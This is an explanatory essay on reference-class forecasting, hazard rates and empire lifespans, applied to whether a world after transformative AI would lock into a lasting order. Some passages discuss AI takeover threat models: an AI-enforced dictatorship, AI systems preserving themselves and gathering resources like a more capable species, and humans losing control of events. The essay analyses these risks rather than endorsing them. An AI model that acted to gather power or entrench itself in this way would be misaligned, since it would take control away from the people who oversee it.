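# Reference-class forecasting and the long-run stability of outcomes after transformative AI

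## What is being forecast, and how history yields a number

Reference-class forecasting estimates how likely an event is by counting how often it happened in similar cases. Insurers use it to price car policies, and planners use it to predict how late a railway will open. A few researchers have used it to estimate whether a world remade by very advanced artificial intelligence would settle into a stable social and political order, and if so, how long that order would last. There is no record of such worlds, so forecasters use the closest cases they can find, such as the lifetimes of states, empires and companies, or the fate of governments during earlier technological revolutions.

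### Transformative AI, stability and lock-in

"Transformative AI" is a term from the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most people took the phrase to mean something much smaller, so he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. In his charts, the change after the industrial revolution is much larger than any around the Black Death or the two world wars. The definition is vague, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a comparable change caused by AI would look like.

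Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects, so a world where AI arrives and little changes does not count as having it. Anyone who forecasts stability "given transformative AI" is already assuming some kind of upheaval, though not necessarily one that brings down governments.

The most careful definitions of stability and lock-in come from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They call a feature of the world very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This is the probability that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. A forecaster may not know whether that probability is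 high, and so can say "there is a 50% chance that this institution is very stable". This is different from saying "this institution has a 50% chance of lasting a century", because it means that the institution may well be nearly permanent, but the forecaster doesn't know whether it is.

Lock-in here is an event. A feature of humanity's long-run future becomes locked in at some time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction would qualify, as would many independent groups of space settlers leaving in different directions and making global coordination permanently impossible.

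Lock-in can happen even if no particular government endures. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives the example of the United States or China becoming the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but which country won could still shape the long run.

The philosopher Toby Ord had described lock-in differently in his 2020 book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". He was concerned with catastrophe, and described the loss of humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, which could mean extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out.

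The definitions disagree about whether lock-in means that a society is unable to change or that it is unlikely to. A ruling group might have full power to abolish its own rule and never do so. Change is possible in that society, so it is hard to call it locked in by Ord's wording, but it plainly is locked in by the wording of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They reject Ord's version because it requires deciding whose abilities count, which gets difficult when, for example, someone has created beings to dislike certain changes. Forethought goes further and treats rulers who could change course but won't as a central case of lock-in.

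The probability version also has drawbacks. It does not distinguish a rash society that freezes its current best guess from a thoughtful one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. Nor does it set a clear threshold for how much uncertainty is "notable". It still seems the better choice for a forecaster, because it is much easier to count how often things persisted in the past than how often they could have changed.

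Some writers use "lock-in" more loosely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) follows the social sciences, where the term covers the processes that make a particular choice hard to reverse. Its history of technology includes Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railways over track width. *What is lock-in?*, an essay for the group Formation Research, applies the term to any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time. A forecaster using that definition would have to count the Great Wall of China and many other things as precedents.

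### Four questions

Someone who asks "will things be stable after AI?" could be asking any of these:

- Do present institutions survive the arrival of transformative AI?
- Does the world afterwards settle into some lasting order, whether or not it resembles the present one?
- How long does that order last?
- Is it good?

A durable dictatorship shows how widely the answers can differ. Suppose a faction in a large democracy uses an army of autonomous weapons to seize power, subdues every rival country, and hands its laws to AI systems that enforce them for 100,000 years. Present institutions do not survive. A lasting order does form, it lasts longer than recorded history, and it is terrible. If the faction instead fell after 12 years, as the Nazi regime did, present institutions would still not have survived, but no lasting order would have formed. If the conqueror were an existing dictatorship,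 at least one present-day government would have survived intact. And if the AI systems enforced a decent constitution with basic human rights, three of the four answers could stay the same as in the first case, but the order would be judged good instead of terrible. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the related point that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming permanent.

Someone who knew only that the governments of 2026 were gone could not tell which of these worlds had come about.

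The literature draws versions of the same distinction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts enormous change first, after which regimes may entrench themselves and last an extremely long time. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, considers a world where humans stop being the main force in events but nothing becomes permanent, with billions of years of unpredictable developments still to come. He also describes a middle case, where military competition never stops and no government can lock in the society it wants, but the competition reliably favours the most ambitious and aggressive beings. In that case the long-run outcome is fairly predictable even though no regime is secure.

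Published probabilities tend to combine the questions. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the premise that a totalitarian regime must emerge, dominate much of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. For roughly the next century, the profile multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt works, which gives about 0.3%. It also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years.

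These two figures are not directly comparable, because their time windows differ by a factor of ten and only Caplan says how long the regime has to last. Neither covers a lasting order that is good or merely mediocre. Caplan's estimate also depends heavily on the number of independent countries. He would lower it to 0.1% if that number does not fall, and raise it to 25% if only one country remains.

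Karnofsky's estimate in *Forecasting transformative AI* also chains probabilities together. It gives about a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century, at least a 50% chance that, if so, humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them will then be *able* to create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. The product is at least about 17%. Because the last step covers only the ability to build such a civilisation, the figure is closer to a claim about what becomes possible than a forecast that the world will become stable.

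### From similar cases to a probability

None of the numbers above came from counting past cases. Counting could help, for example, a friend in Ohio who is opening a café and wants to know whether it will still be there in ten years.

A forecaster could start with American businesses in general. Of the business locations that opened in the United States in 2013, 34.7% were still open in 2023 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024, *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating*). The 2013 openings are the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar enough to the new one. The 34.7% is the base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. A forecast that starts from the base rate, before considering the details of the new business, takes the outside view.

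The inside view works from the details and causes of the case at hand, such as whether the rent is affordable, whether the friend has run a café before, and whether there is an office block across the street that will stay full. Most people start with these details and never consider the base rate. The usual advice is to use both, taking the base rate as a prior (the probability one holds before adding evidence specific to the case) and adjusting it up or down based on the details. Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who says their startup will be the next Google. Nearly all startups fall far short of that, including those whose founders expected it, so the founder has to explain what makes this one different.

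Details that feel decisive can turn out to matter little. Everyone "knows" that restaurants fail constantly. In older figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, new firms in leisure and hospitality, the sector that includes restaurants, had survival rates of 65% after two years and 44% after four, only slightly below the average for all sectors. The friend's café deserves a small markdown for being a café and not a large one. (Whether to start from all businesses, from hospitality or from cafés in Ohio is a real problem, and a much worse one for AI.)

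The 0.3% from 80,000 Hours is an inside-view estimate, made by guessing the probability of each step and multiplying the guesses. Such estimates can change a great deal when the guesses change. *David Althaus's Shortform* quoted the same profile as putting the risk at about 1 in 30,000. The profile's later text puts it at 1 in 330, and 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, a copy of the profile on a discussion forum, mentions updates in response to feedback. If Althaus copied the figure correctly, the estimate rose about ninetyfold between drafts. An outside view offers some protection against such changes if a suitable reference class exists.

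### The hazard rate

A base rate like 34.7% over ten years applies only to ten-year periods. Forecasts about AI concern centuries or much longer, so forecasters use the hazard rate to extend a record to other time spans. The hazard rate is the chance that something still in existence ends in the next unit of time. If 1 in 300 of today's states will be gone in a year, the hazard rate is 1/300 per year.

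The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − 1/m, where 1/m is the yearly hazard, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. Cut the years into ever smaller slices and the product approaches

P(survive T years) = exp(−T/m)

where m is the mean lifetime. Take states with a mean lifetime of 300 years and ask about the next century. The exponent is −100/300, and exp(−1/3) is about 0.72, so such a state has a 72% chance of lasting another hundred years. Over 300 years the chance is 37%, not 50%, because a few very long-lived states pull the mean above the median (which is about 208 years). Over 1,000 years it is under 4%. Over 10,000 years it is so small that the number has no practical meaning.

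The formula is memoryless, meaning that age makes no difference, so a state founded last year and one founded in the Middle Ages both get 72%. Whether real institutions behave this way has to be checked against fitted lifetimes, as can be done for businesses. If 34.7% of businesses survive ten years at a constant hazard, their mean lifetime must be about 9.4 years, and the formula then predicts that 90% survive their first year and 59% their first five. *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024* (Jerry Van Dyke, 2025) gives the actual Bureau of Labor Statistics figures as 79.6% and 50.6%, so young businesses fail faster than predicted. Older ones fail more slowly. The formula predicts that about 9% remain open after 23 years, but *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2018) reports twice that, though for businesses that opened two decades earlier.

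The hazard is the share of surviving businesses that closes each year. If we treat Van Dyke's figures as points on one curve, it falls from about 20% in the first year to about 7% a year between years five and ten. A flattening survival curve is not enough to show that the hazard is falling. The Bureau's report on the 2013 openings notes that survival typically declines less steeply as time passes, but a constant hazard produces that pattern too, since fewer businesses are left to close each year.

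The same mathematics can also estimate when a lasting order will begin, rather than when an existing one will end. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should be expected to enter one eventually. With a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the probability of having entered is 63% after a thousand years and above 99.99% after ten thousand. Karnofsky reasons similarly that societies without lock-in keep getting new chances to adopt it, and that even a few years in which society wants it could be enough to establish it.

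That argument holds only if the world never leaves the stable state. If the state instead has an ordinary mean lifetime of 300 years, and a world in flux enters it once per thousand years on average, the world will spend about 23% of its time there, in separate spells. Whether the world "eventually settles" therefore depends on whether AI could push an institution's hazard rate close to zero. For an institution to have even a 50% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly hazard must be no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million. A record of a few thousand years cannot show a hazard that low, so the case for it has to rest on an argument about causes.

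### What the available studies measure

Most available studies address either the question about present institutions or one outside the four. Records of how long states and companies have lasted show how often particular institutions end. Work specifically on AI more often concerns whether humanity will go extinct or whether AI systems will come to control most of the world's resources.

Applying any of this to a lasting order after AI takes an extra assumption, which differs in each case. To use the lifetimes of states, we have to assume that a future world order would end about as often as a single country does, and for about the same reasons. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Countries often fell to their neighbours, and a world government would have none. On the other hand, a system of many countries can outlive all its members. An estimate of extinction risk covers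 one kind of lock-in, but not what people would do if humanity survives. A forecast that AI systems will hold most resources doesn't cover how long those systems, or the arrangements they make, would last.

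## How forecasters choose a reference class

A café in Ohio belongs to several classes at once, and a forecaster who knew the survival rate of each class would still not know which rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Forecasters could place transformative AI in dozens of classes that have little in common.

### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He pointed out that every single thing has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was whether John Smith, an Englishman aged fifty with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. An insurer who looked up Englishmen of fifty would get a very different answer from one who looked up people with consumption.

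Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, later proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. If the insurer has good figures for consumptive Englishmen of fifty, it should use those. But if it has one good table for Englishmen of fifty, another for consumptives of every age, and none for people who are both, Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle which to use, because neither class contains the other. Narrowing further doesn't help, because it ends at a class containing only John Smith, who is still alive and so provides no mortality data.

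In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects nearly everyone, not only people who define probability as a frequency. He finds versions of each of the other main interpretations that face it, including the one where a probability is someone's degree of belief. He thinks the versions that escape it leave unclear why anyone should act on a probability. His partial remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. "The chance that Smith reaches sixty-one" is then incomplete without a condition such as "given that he is an Englishman of fifty", and there is no single true chance. Hájek concedes that the insurer still has to decide which conditional chance to use when setting the premium.

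*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, as a hospital might for thousands of patients, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The transition to a world with transformative AI is an individual case, so by this argument the tools cannot solve the problem there.

### The evidence for starting from a class

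The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team writing a school curriculum. The members guessed that they would need about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox, who had made the same guess as everyone else, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke that shouldn't count as evidence. He argues more generally that a properly chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view is far off, but he doesn't explain in the article how to choose the class properly.

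Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers treat their problems as unique, neglect past statistics, and anchor on their own plans. They wrote that when the inside and outside views are applied with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Zach Freitas-Groff quotes that line in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, an attempt to compile reference classes for the dangers of superhuman AI.

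Most of the hard data come from construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the idea into a routine method. A planner collects past projects of the same type, calculates how far each exceeded its original estimate, and raises the new estimate to match. Railways have gone over budget by 40% on average, so an estimate of £1 billion for a new line becomes £1.4 billion. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers in *Reference class forecasting* (2025) and reported average overruns of 96% for dams and 157% for Olympic Games. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* describes how planners traditionally added a fixed contingency instead, often 10%. Flyvbjerg writes in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the new method was first used in practice on a tram line in Edinburgh. Park writes in *Curbing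 cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that Britain made it mandatory for major projects in 2003, while American planners have mostly ignored their own association's advice to adopt it.

Tests of the method mostly favour it, though some are small. One comparison in the review used 420 completed buildings in Turkey and found that reference classes improved the cost forecasts. Another found that they beat two standard techniques, but used data from only one construction project. A study of Icelandic roads and other transport projects found no clear reason to switch to the method, perhaps because the existing forecasts were fairly good. Some critics think overruns come more from complexity and ordinary error than from optimism, and object that correcting by past averages leaves the causes unexamined. Cantarelli and colleagues consider the dispute over causes far from settled.

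Another Turkish study found that reference classes gave the best forecasts early in a project, but that other statistical methods did better after the design stage. This may be the most relevant result for AI. Forecasters of a world after transformative AI are at a very early stage and have no design to examine, which is a point in favour of the outside view.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments on world events. He and Dan Gardner report in their book *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

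All of these people had advantages that a forecaster of life after AI lacks. The Turkish researchers had 420 buildings to draw on, while Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI gives two comparable past events, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A tournament forecaster finds out fairly soon whether an event happened, and after a few hundred questions can see whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Someone who forecasts that a social order will last a thousand years won't live to see whether it does. Construction planners also know from recorded overruns which way they tend to be wrong, but there is no such record for forecasts about centuries of social order.

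In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, recalls being told that any attempt to understand AGI take-off must use the outside view because no one has ever seen one happen. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many take-offs to count. Freitas-Groff, by contrast, thinks it's best to approach a new problem with a method that has worked on problems where people could observe the results. Kokotajlo is right that the outside view loses most of its proven advantage here. But the inside view has no record of success on this kind of question either, so the construction studies don't show which of the two is better for AI.

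### A technology or a species?

Forecasters have some working rules for choosing a reference class. Two classes that often come up in discussions of AI, "a new technology" and "a more capable species", are a good test of those rules.

A forecaster should choose a reference class that shares the causes that matter to the forecast. Steam power and the printing press changed who had money, weapons and information, but people still made all the decisions, so the technology class fits AI as long as people remain in charge of it. If they don't, the species class fits. Freitas-Groff points out that most arguments about AI danger are about intelligence in general. If any sufficiently capable agent will try to preserve itself and gather resources, clever animals should do so too, and forecasters can check this against the history of animals.

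The comparison with other species has problems, too. Disease, predation and over-harvesting may explain much of what happened to other animals, and none of them seems to have much to do with software. Freitas-Groff replies that all three are ways of expanding into an ecosystem without regard for the other species there. A harder objection to answer is that humans may get to design AI, whereas other animals had no say in what humans were like. He also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. If Carlsmith is right, a gap in intelligence is not enough to give one species power over another, and the forecaster has to find out what else gave humans their power.

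A reference class has to match the forecast in its outcome as well as its cause. Humans have dominated other large animals for many thousands of years, while human governments have been replaced many times. So the species class could support a forecast that AI systems would stay dominant for a very long time, but not a forecast that any particular arrangement among them would last.

A class also needs enough cases. With three cases, one different result moves the base rate by 33 percentage points. Timelines of historic inventions are long, but hardly any of the inventions on them changed society as much as transformative AI would by definition. The species class starts with one case, humans. Freitas-Groff widens it to the eight species of great ape and then to about 450 species of primate. Since only humans caused widespread extinctions, as far as he knows, the average share of large animal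 species lost after a newcomer's arrival falls from 50% to about 6% and then to 0.1%. Reichenbach's rule was supposed to manage this conflict between sample size and similarity, which is severe here because each step towards a decent sample adds cases, such as lemurs, that resemble AI less.

Ideally the forecaster would also choose the class before looking at its rate, to avoid picking whichever class gives the number they want. Medical researchers register what they will measure before a trial begins for the same reason. This is close to impossible with history, because forecasters already know that the mammoths died out and that no invention has caused human extinction. Anyone who picks the species class therefore knows it will give a high probability of catastrophe. Even within the technology class, a forecaster who wants to count "inventions that looked threatening at the time" has to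 guess what would have frightened people, while knowing that humanity survived all of it.

Forecasters can instead state their criterion and publish the cases it excluded. Freitas-Groff partly does this. He considered counting the disappearance of minority languages and the decline of self-employment as examples of what powerful organisations do to individuals. He left both out of his extinction figures because much of each trend reflects absorption rather than extinction. He explains this choice, so readers who disagree can include them.

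Using several classes gives some protection against a bad choice. Freitas-Groff weights classes equally by default, reduces the weight of near-duplicates, and departs from equal weights when he thinks the intuitive case for a class is strong enough. He gives the species class the most weight. Averaging across classes can conflict with choosing classes that share causes with the case being forecast. If AI really is like a new species, averaging in the recall rate for cars, which belongs to another of his classes, only makes the forecast worse. But a forecaster who feels certain about the right analogy has the most to gain from averaging.

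Then comes the adjustment. In Kahneman's example, someone guesses the height of a woman in a city by starting from the average for women there, and raises the guess on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. For probabilities, Freitas-Groff suggests asking what odds ratio an argument implies. The calculation is

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the forecast is true ÷ how likely it is if the forecast is false)

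Suppose a reference class gives a 20% chance that a lasting order will form, or odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster then learns something about AI that is three times as likely in worlds heading for a lasting order as in other worlds. The odds become 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%.

Forecasters risk counting the same fact twice when they adjust a base rate. If a forecaster chose the species class because AI systems can act on their own, the base rate already reflects that, and raising the estimate again for the same reason is a mistake. A forecaster who started from technologies should make that adjustment, and it should be large. In principle, the resulting estimate should be close to that of someone who starts from species and adjusts for human design. If the two estimates remain far apart, the forecasters disagree about the causes, and looking up more base rates won't do much to settle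 the disagreement.

### Three objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, complained in an essay called *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* that people use the phrase "outside view" to end arguments. *Inside outside view* reproduces his main example. People are too optimistic about when they will finish their Christmas shopping, and last year's optimism is a good guide to this year's because one Christmas is much like the next. The invention of the Internet is much less similar to the invention of agriculture. So if one person forecasts the Internet's effects from agriculture and another from television, both can claim the outside view, and they have no way to resolve their disagreement.

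Advocates of the outside view often say that it works even though it feels wrong. That may be true of building projects, but it also lets them dismiss every objection to their chosen reference class as the feeling of wrongness they expected. Freitas-Groff responds that a reference class should be a starting point for discussion, and he recommends updating further from his own figures. This seems right, although it means giving up the claim that an outside view should be preferred just because it is an outside view.

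Kokotajlo objects to the phrase "outside view." He says it originally meant reference-class forecasting, but he has heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, averaging several methods, and finding an idea too much like science fiction. One well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive is on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of things they call inside views. His impression is that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and he worries that people trust the other 80% because of the reputation reference classes earned. He has nothing against most of these methods, but he wants people to name the one they are using.

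By his standards, many of the classes in this field are analogies rather than reference classes. An analogy can have a small sample and weaker similarities, and his own example is the choice between seeing AI as a technology and seeing it as a new intelligent species. The survival of American businesses is a reference class for a café, while "what humans did to mammoths" is an analogy, even when a forecaster gets a number from it. That number can still be useful, but the forecaster should be readier to move away from it.

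Critics of "reference-class tennis" complain that each side picks the class that suits it, the other side answers with a different one, and they end up arguing from intuition again. Freitas-Groff finds this informative but "not all that damning". He argues that some classes are more plausible than others even when there are dozens, and that the spread of their rates gives some idea of a reasonable range. Comparing classes also shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his own collection, the more weight one gives to humans' effect on other animals, the more worrying AI looks.

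The last part of the reply is the most convincing. Two people who say 2% and 40% have little to discuss until they find that one is thinking of past inventions and the other of extinct mammals. They can then argue about whether AI will act on its own, a question on which there is evidence. The range itself deserves less trust, because it covers only the classes that somebody thought of and could find data for. Freitas-Groff's priors for human extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Still, someone who puts the chance at 90% can see that none of the averages in his collection is that high, and that they are relying on an argument about causes.

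### How much history to count

Before anyone picks a reference class, people often feel that one side has more to prove. Karnofsky tries to give forecasters a way to check this feeling. He suggests that when a claim strikes someone as "too wild", there is usually a simple and relevant way of looking at things that makes the claim look very unlikely. For a founder who expected to build the next Google, that meant looking at how other startups had fared. The person making the claim then has to supply enough evidence to overcome that prior.

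A forecaster's prior depends on which period of history they use. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about 200 years, and transformative AI could mean growth of 100% a year or more, which looks absurd next to that record. Over the whole of economic history, however, growth has mostly accelerated, so the steady period looks like the exception. One projection of the longer trend reaches explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, sometime between 2043 and 2065.

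Karnofsky relies on the projection only cautiously. He notes an open debate over whether growth accelerated throughout or moved through several separate periods, and the projection's author wants people to read it loosely. He also admits the recent steadiness of growth makes him sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

Karnofsky applies the same treatment to the claim that this is the most important century. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, any given century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation could last for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. But he thinks a future that long would put everyone alive today among the earliest people, which makes it more plausible that the present is unusually important.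 If a stable galaxy-wide civilisation begins at some point in the next 100,000 years, each century in that period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that launches it.

His own estimate was 15–30%. To get from 1 in 1,000 to 20%, he would need evidence about 250 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Karnofsky accepts that the claim carries a burden of proof and argues that the unusual features of the present, such as how recently work on AI began, help to meet it.

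The forecast depends on the unit used to measure past effort as well as on how long that effort has lasted. One report he summarises estimates when AGI will arrive from little more than the effort spent so far without success. If people had been trying for 10,000 years, a few more decades would seem unlikely to produce it. But if the forecaster counts researchers' time or computing power instead of years, much of the total effort falls in the coming decades, even if the count starts at the beginning of civilisation. With 1956 as the default start, the report's best guess in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

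Karnofsky distrusts priors so general that they would rule out any dramatic claim. He reasons that some people presumably do live in the most important century, and such priors would reliably lead them to deny it. But he grants that most people who have claimed enormous stakes for their cause must have been wrong.

How much stability seems normal also depends on how much history a forecaster counts. Over the last two centuries, governments have fallen and borders have moved many times, so an order that lasts 10,000 years seems very unlikely. But anatomically modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time populations were very small and technology accumulated very slowly. Over that longer period, millennia with little change were common and the last few centuries are the exception. The shorter record is probably the better guide to what happens to governments,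 because foraging bands had none. A forecaster who prefers it should give that reason, since the longer record is just as real.

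## How long states, empires and companies have lasted

Researchers who have measured how long premodern states and empires lasted mostly get averages of two to three centuries. They disagree about whether a state becomes more likely to fall as it gets older. Much of that disagreement seems to come from how they define a state and date its end, so those choices matter to anyone applying the averages to a world after transformative AI.

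### Three collections of dead states

Samuel Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires from 3000 BCE to 600 CE, using dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled in the 1970s. He modelled their lifespans with an exponential curve with a mean of about 220 years, which gives an empire roughly a 1 in 220 chance of ending each year, regardless of its age. The more flexible gamma and log-normal curves fitted his data better, but he kept the exponential because it has only one parameter and because there was no tested explanation of how empires end to justify a more complicated curve.

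Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, tested whether the lifetimes of 168 empires from the last five thousand years fit an exponential distribution. He counts a state as an empire if it can enforce its laws and also governs at least one subordinate territory, which excludes federations of equals. The mean lifetime was 298 years, the median 210 and the standard deviation 310. An exponential distribution with the same mean would have a median of 207 years and a standard deviation of 298, both close to the observed values.

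The curve also fits long-lived empires fairly well. It predicts that about six of the 168 should reach a thousand years, and five did: the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, Elam in what is now Iran, Rome, Byzantium and the Republic of Venice. But the Pandyans and Elam each lasted around 2,000 years, and the curve would produce an empire that old only about once in five samples of this size.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) got a different answer in *The vulnerability of aging states*, which covers 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE. They used survival analysis, which measures how many of the states that reached each age ended soon afterwards. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. As a check, they analysed 291 polities from Seshat, an online databank run by historians and archaeologists, and found a similar pattern.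 In *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (BBC, 2025), the team adds that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. They also used both early and late estimates for disputed dates.

A state's risk of falling climbs with age and then levels off, so a few states can last far longer than the rest. On Scheffer's figures, a 400-year-old state is about as likely to fall next year as a 250-year-old one, which makes the title of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) a bit misleading. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's account of the research, so very few people live past 100.

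The 324 states come from the MOROS dataset, which Kemp and a colleague built from older databases, an encyclopedia of empire and specialist histories (Kemp 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that takes resources from a population by force and imposes rules on it within some territory. A state ends when its form, function or sovereignty changes significantly, which can mean anything from a coup that puts a new family on the throne to the collapse of a whole society. Kemp used the dates that historians commonly accept, and he admits that historians don't share a definition of when a state ends.

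### Do states age?

Ciliberti tested his exponential curve with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a curve and the data. He got p = 0.71, meaning that if lifetimes were exponential, a gap at least that big would appear by chance 71% of the time. The test therefore doesn't reject the curve, but it might not reject many other curves either. Ciliberti calls the result strong evidence for the exponential model, then withdraws most of that claim in a footnote. The test was also fairly lenient, because he estimated the curve's mean from the same data he was testing. Correcting for this would lower p, but it would stay well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

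Arbesman's data suggest that an empire's risk of ending changes with age, contrary to his conclusion. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* lists all 41 durations, and only one is under 50 years. A constant hazard would have produced about eight. The gamma curve allows for this because its hazard can start low, rise, and then level off, the same pattern Scheffer and colleagues found. A gamma curve fitted to the 41 durations has a shape parameter of about 1.7, where 1 would mean no ageing. If the hazard were constant, the gamma curve would improve on the exponential by this much less than 2% of the time.

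Arbesman and Scheffer may disagree less than they seem to, but not necessarily because empires become more likely to collapse as they age. The table dates each empire from "adulthood" instead of its founding. It dates Rome from the year 0 and gives it a duration of 400 years, which leaves out its centuries as a city-state and a growing republic. An empire that fell apart before adulthood would not be in the table, so this dating makes young empires look safer than they were.

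MOROS might have a similar problem. One of Kemp's criteria for a state is that its institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. A conqueror's realm that fell apart at his death might well fail that test, which would exclude some of the shortest-lived states from the dataset. Ancient states that lasted only a few years are also less likely to have left records.

Suppose every state has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, and historians never hear about half of those that end within 50 years. The states they do know about will appear to have only a 0.27% chance of ending each year until age 50, and 0.5% after that, even though the real chance is the same at every age.

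Ciliberti's data include more short-lived states than Scheffer's. The shortest-lived are the First Mexican Empire, Queen Zenobia's Palmyra, the Third Reich and the Korean Empire. Three of these four arose after 1800, when Scheffer's sample stops. Recent failures are well documented, so a sample that includes them will show a higher risk of failure at young ages and a flatter curve overall.

States missing from the data could easily explain a low hazard in the first few decades. They are a worse explanation for a hazard that keeps rising for two hundred years, because historians would have to have overlooked many states that lasted a century or more. Scheffer's result therefore deserves some weight. The agreement with Seshat is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Kemp used Seshat as one of his main sources for MOROS.

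The team also cites archaeological evidence that, among the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, populations recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts shortly before a collapse. Their cycles of growth and collapse averaged about two centuries. These findings would fit with societies becoming less resilient over time, although they come from farming populations, not states.

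Pooling many states can also hide what happens to each one. Suppose half of all states have a mean lifetime of 100 years, half have a mean of 500, and none of them ages. The combined hazard starts at 0.6% a year. After 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the hazard among the survivors is about 0.33%. A falling hazard could mean only that the weak states ended first. For the same reason, the levelling-off that Scheffer and colleagues found after two centuries doesn't show that individual states stop ageing. Some might keep getting weaker while sturdier ones make up a growing share of the survivors.

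Older modern states seem to have less political unrest. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* compares countries' ages with an index of unrest for 1919–2015. Average unrest in states more than 200 years old was less than a thirtieth of the level in states under nine years old. This is consistent with Scheffer's findings, since a state can survive a lot of unrest or end in a single quiet coup. Today's old states are also the ones that survived, and many of the youngest were former colonies that started out with weak institutions.

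People's views on whether states age affect their views on what ends them. Ciliberti suspects that large empires fall mainly because of rare outside events, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on Scheffer's team, thinks that such events are often just triggers, and that conditions inside a state determine whether it falls. The survival curves can't settle this. Kemp hopes to add the reasons each state ended to MOROS, which would help much more than fitting another curve to the same dates.

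### One state or several?

Even for Rome, a forecaster can choose from several lifespans. Rome lasts 400 years in Arbesman's data and just over a thousand in Ciliberti's, which treat it as a single entity. In MOROS, the move from Republic to Empire counts as the end of a state. Byzantium lasts 350 years in Arbesman's table, to about 745, but more than a thousand in Ciliberti's data. Historians can argue that it ended with the loss of much of its territory in the seventh century, the fall of its capital to crusaders in 1204, or the capital's fall to the Ottomans in 1453.

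The sources disagree even more about Elam. Arbesman's table gives it 1,000 years and Ciliberti about 2,000, while Kemp left it out. He also left out Venice and 28 other polities because he wasn't sure they were states or because their dates were too uncertain.

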